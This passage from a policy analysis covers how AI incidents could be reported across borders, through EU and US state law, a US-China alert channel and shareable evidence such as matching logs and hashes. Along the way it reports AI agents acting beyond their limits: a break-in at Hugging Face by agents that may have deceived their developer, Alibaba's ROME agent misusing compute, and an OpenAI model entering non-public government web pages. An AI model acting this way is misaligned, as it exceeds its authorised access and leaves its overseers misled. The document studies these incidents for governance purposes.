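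A partner's employee can also report directly to the AI Office through the confidential online channel it opened in November 2025. The AI Office could then question a Chinese developer that sells in Europe, and since August 2026 it has also had the power to fine one. It could not inspect a laboratory in China. There is no public case of a representative resigning over a Chinese developer's breach, or of a Chinese developer reporting a serious incident under the Act.

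### State laws in the United States

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which might uncover accidents they had not reported.

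| Rule | Whom it binds | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | The EU representative of a developer based elsewhere | Immediately on ending the mandate | AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risks | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
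| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers with annual revenue above US$500 million | 72 hours | The state |

None of the three state laws exempts foreign developers, so a Chinese company that offered a large enough model in these states could fall under them. Several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200 chips. That many chips would take nearly four months at full theoretical speed to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies can combine these with other chips, and Chinese developers seldom publish how much computing they used, so it is hard to tell whether any has passed the threshold. No Chinese company is publicly known to have filed a report in California, but the state keeps the reports confidential.

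The state laws place no reporting duty on a developer's cloud provider, chip supplier or shareholders. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to its emergency office, so an engineer at a cloud company could file a report about a Chinese customer. But a loss of control or a theft of weights counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

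### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. Later that year the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but the talks then lapsed for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, the two governments agreed to resume the talks.

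On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, during President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". Their statements were almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

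By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to co-ordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

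Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other about a serious incident involving its own models. To pass on a foreign partner's warning, Washington would instead have to tell Beijing about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The public statements neither rule this out nor provide for it. A two-country channel also doesn't help a partner from Malaysia or Germany, and New Zealand would not have had access to one like it in 2008.

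Chinese officials might also not answer a call. They left calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, adds that calls on the two countries' defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice. It recommends a voluntary channel that civilian agencies would run and keep ready with routine exchanges. Officials would use it to share technical facts about accidents, thefts and loss of control, not to accuse each other or trade intelligence.

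Speed matters most when an accident looks like an attack. American and Chinese experts warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible. Less dangerous versions of this have already happened. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during internal training and evaluation. Australia is an American ally, and the United States would be much less forgiving if a Chinese AI agent did the same to an American agency.

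A company would also have to work out which officials to approach. Framatome knew to write to the Department of Energy because the export rules named it. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society, lists nine American bodies or groups of bodies with some role in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or for talking with other countries about risks. It describes a similar problem in China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that the AI talks are mainly co-ordinated by the two governments' trade negotiators. They meet often, which helps, but a warning passed through them could look like a bargaining move.

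### Reports within 48 hours

A short policy paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, offers a concrete design that predates the September agreement. Each government would report a serious incident within 48 hours through existing secure contacts. The reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. They would summarise what failed, whether the developer had contained it, how much harm it did and what would happen next. A government should report if an AI system caused any of the following:

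- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above US$200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour

An official could apply these thresholds quickly, which is not yet possible with the real channel. But they would miss many incidents a foreign partner might want to report. ROME, Alibaba's agent, harmed nobody and mostly wasted its developers' computing power. Neither a model that escaped and was caught before it did damage nor an accident that killed one person would count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers near misses and voluntary reports as well as mandatory thresholds. The 48-hour proposal would benefit from including near misses.

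The deadline also runs from the incident rather than its discovery. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to connect it to its own models. Under the proposal, the US government would have missed the deadline by a week without anyone hiding anything.

Secrecy and voluntary reporting make it easier for both governments to agree, but they would not have solved the problem in the Sanlu case. Shijiazhuang's officials would not have volunteered a report, and Beijing cannot pass on incidents that city officials hide from it. The paper also proposes that developers from both countries review the reports together, so Chinese companies would be describing their failures to American competitors. It gives foreign partners no role.

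In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the two countries' consultations about military encounters at sea. It would agree on definitions and notification procedures. It would also review incidents afterwards, giving the two governments a place to examine disputed claims.

### Why outsiders might not believe an American company

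New Zealand was a credible source in 2008. It had just signed a free trade agreement with China and had no evident interest in embarrassing its new partner, and its largest company stood to lose money. Laboratories could also check its warning independently by buying a tin of Sanlu's formula and testing it.

Taishan was harder to check from outside, since only the plant could sample its cooling water. But the gas was measured, French engineers could interpret the measurement, and inspectors could look at the rods once the reactor stopped. Hardly anyone denied that there was gas in the water, and the dispute was mostly about whether the Chinese limit was too high.

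An American company that accused a Chinese AI laboratory would be trusted much less from the start. The US government restricts China's access to chips and says openly that it wants to stay ahead. In November 2026 Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. China's commerce ministry would probably reject a claim about a runaway agent, as it rejected the accusation against Moonshot. Many governments with no stake in the dispute would be unsure whom to believe.

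The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks from their products. If that is right, outsiders have little published material for checking a claim about a Chinese developer. But the review appeared on a site that describes Chinese AI investment as part of a "whole-of-society" approach to warfare, so a Chinese reader would have some reason to discount it. The finding also leaves out disclosures like the one ROME's developers made in a technical report.

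American witnesses have different motives. A rival developer gains if customers lose confidence in a Chinese model, whereas a data-centre operator that reports a client loses that client's business. The operator's warning therefore deserves more weight. A warning is also more credible when it includes something embarrassing to the company that gives it, such as a failure to follow up earlier alerts. The most alarming phrase in Framatome's memo, by contrast, helped the company's application.

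Companies from countries outside the US-China rivalry are closer to New Zealand's position. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a Malaysian operator, a German carmaker or a Dutch investor as an agent of Washington, although it might still try.

### What would persuade outsiders

An AI incident leaves digital records. A company can copy these records but can also forge them, and they often contain information it can't publish. Server logs may expose other customers. A record of how an agent broke into a system could show others how to do the same, and publishing information from American intelligence might reveal its source.

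| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching logs from an operator and a victim | The attack came from computers that the Chinese company rented | Whether an AI agent, an employee or an intruder controlled them |
| The agent's own records | What the agent did, step by step | Whether anyone had altered the records, which usually only the developer holds |
| A test that others can repeat on the model | The model can behave this way | Whether it did so in the laboratory |
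| An admission by the developer | That the incident happened | How complete the account is |

Matching logs are the most promising of these for a foreign operator, because two unconnected companies would have recorded the same event. Suppose a victim suffers three break-ins, and the operator finds that one customer's servers sent suspicious traffic during only five hours of a 720-hour month. A break-in at a random time has a 1 in 144 chance of falling in those hours. If the break-ins were unrelated to the customer and to each other, all three would fall in those hours by chance about once in three million cases.

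A match is weaker evidence if the operator searched many customers to find it. Among 1,000 customers whose traffic was equally patchy, the chance that at least one would match by accident rises to about one in 3,000. The match would still be strong evidence of whose computers were involved. To show that an agent was acting on its own, investigators would need the developer's records, as ROME's team did.

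A company can also show that its evidence existed by a certain date without publishing it. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The company could give the string for its logs to a notary or another government. If it released the logs a year later, anyone could confirm they were the same. The hash would not prove that the logs were accurate when the company made them, so an outside examiner would still have to look at the machines.

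Outsiders could try to reproduce the behaviour if they could run the model, as Frontier Security could with Kimi K3. But an accident may involve a model that its developer never releases. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested the two governments could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Agreed formats for logs and tests would make a later claim easier to check.

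### A quiet warning needs less proof

A partner who warns Beijing privately only has to persuade an official that the matter is worth investigating. That official can then demand the AI developer's training records, which no foreign accuser can do. In 2008 New Zealand's embassy did not need laboratory results that would satisfy a court, because Chinese inspectors could test the milk themselves.

A government can reasonably pass on a private warning that it would be reckless to announce, because a needless inspection does less harm than a false public accusation. To use invented figures, suppose that missing a real incident would do 100 units of harm and a needless inspection would do 1. If p is the chance that the warning is true, inspecting makes sense when 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above about 1%. Now suppose that a false public accusation would do 50 units of damage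 to trade and trust, and that a true one would prevent the same 100 units of harm. Accusing then makes sense only when p is above one third.

A warning to Beijing works only if Beijing wants to know. Gansu's health bureau was a Chinese source with no foreign motive, yet the Health Ministry held its report for eight weeks. At Taishan, the central regulator already had the readings. Beijing could also suspect that a warning about a leading AI laboratory was a trick to interrupt the laboratory's work or to learn from the response what the laboratory was building. If officials inspected the laboratory and kept the result to themselves, the partner might never find out whether it had been right.

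A partner outside China could guard against some of this by giving a third country a hash of its logs on the day it warned Beijing. If a victim came forward months later and Beijing denied that anything had happened, the partner could release the logs and use the hash to show that it had not made them up after the fact.
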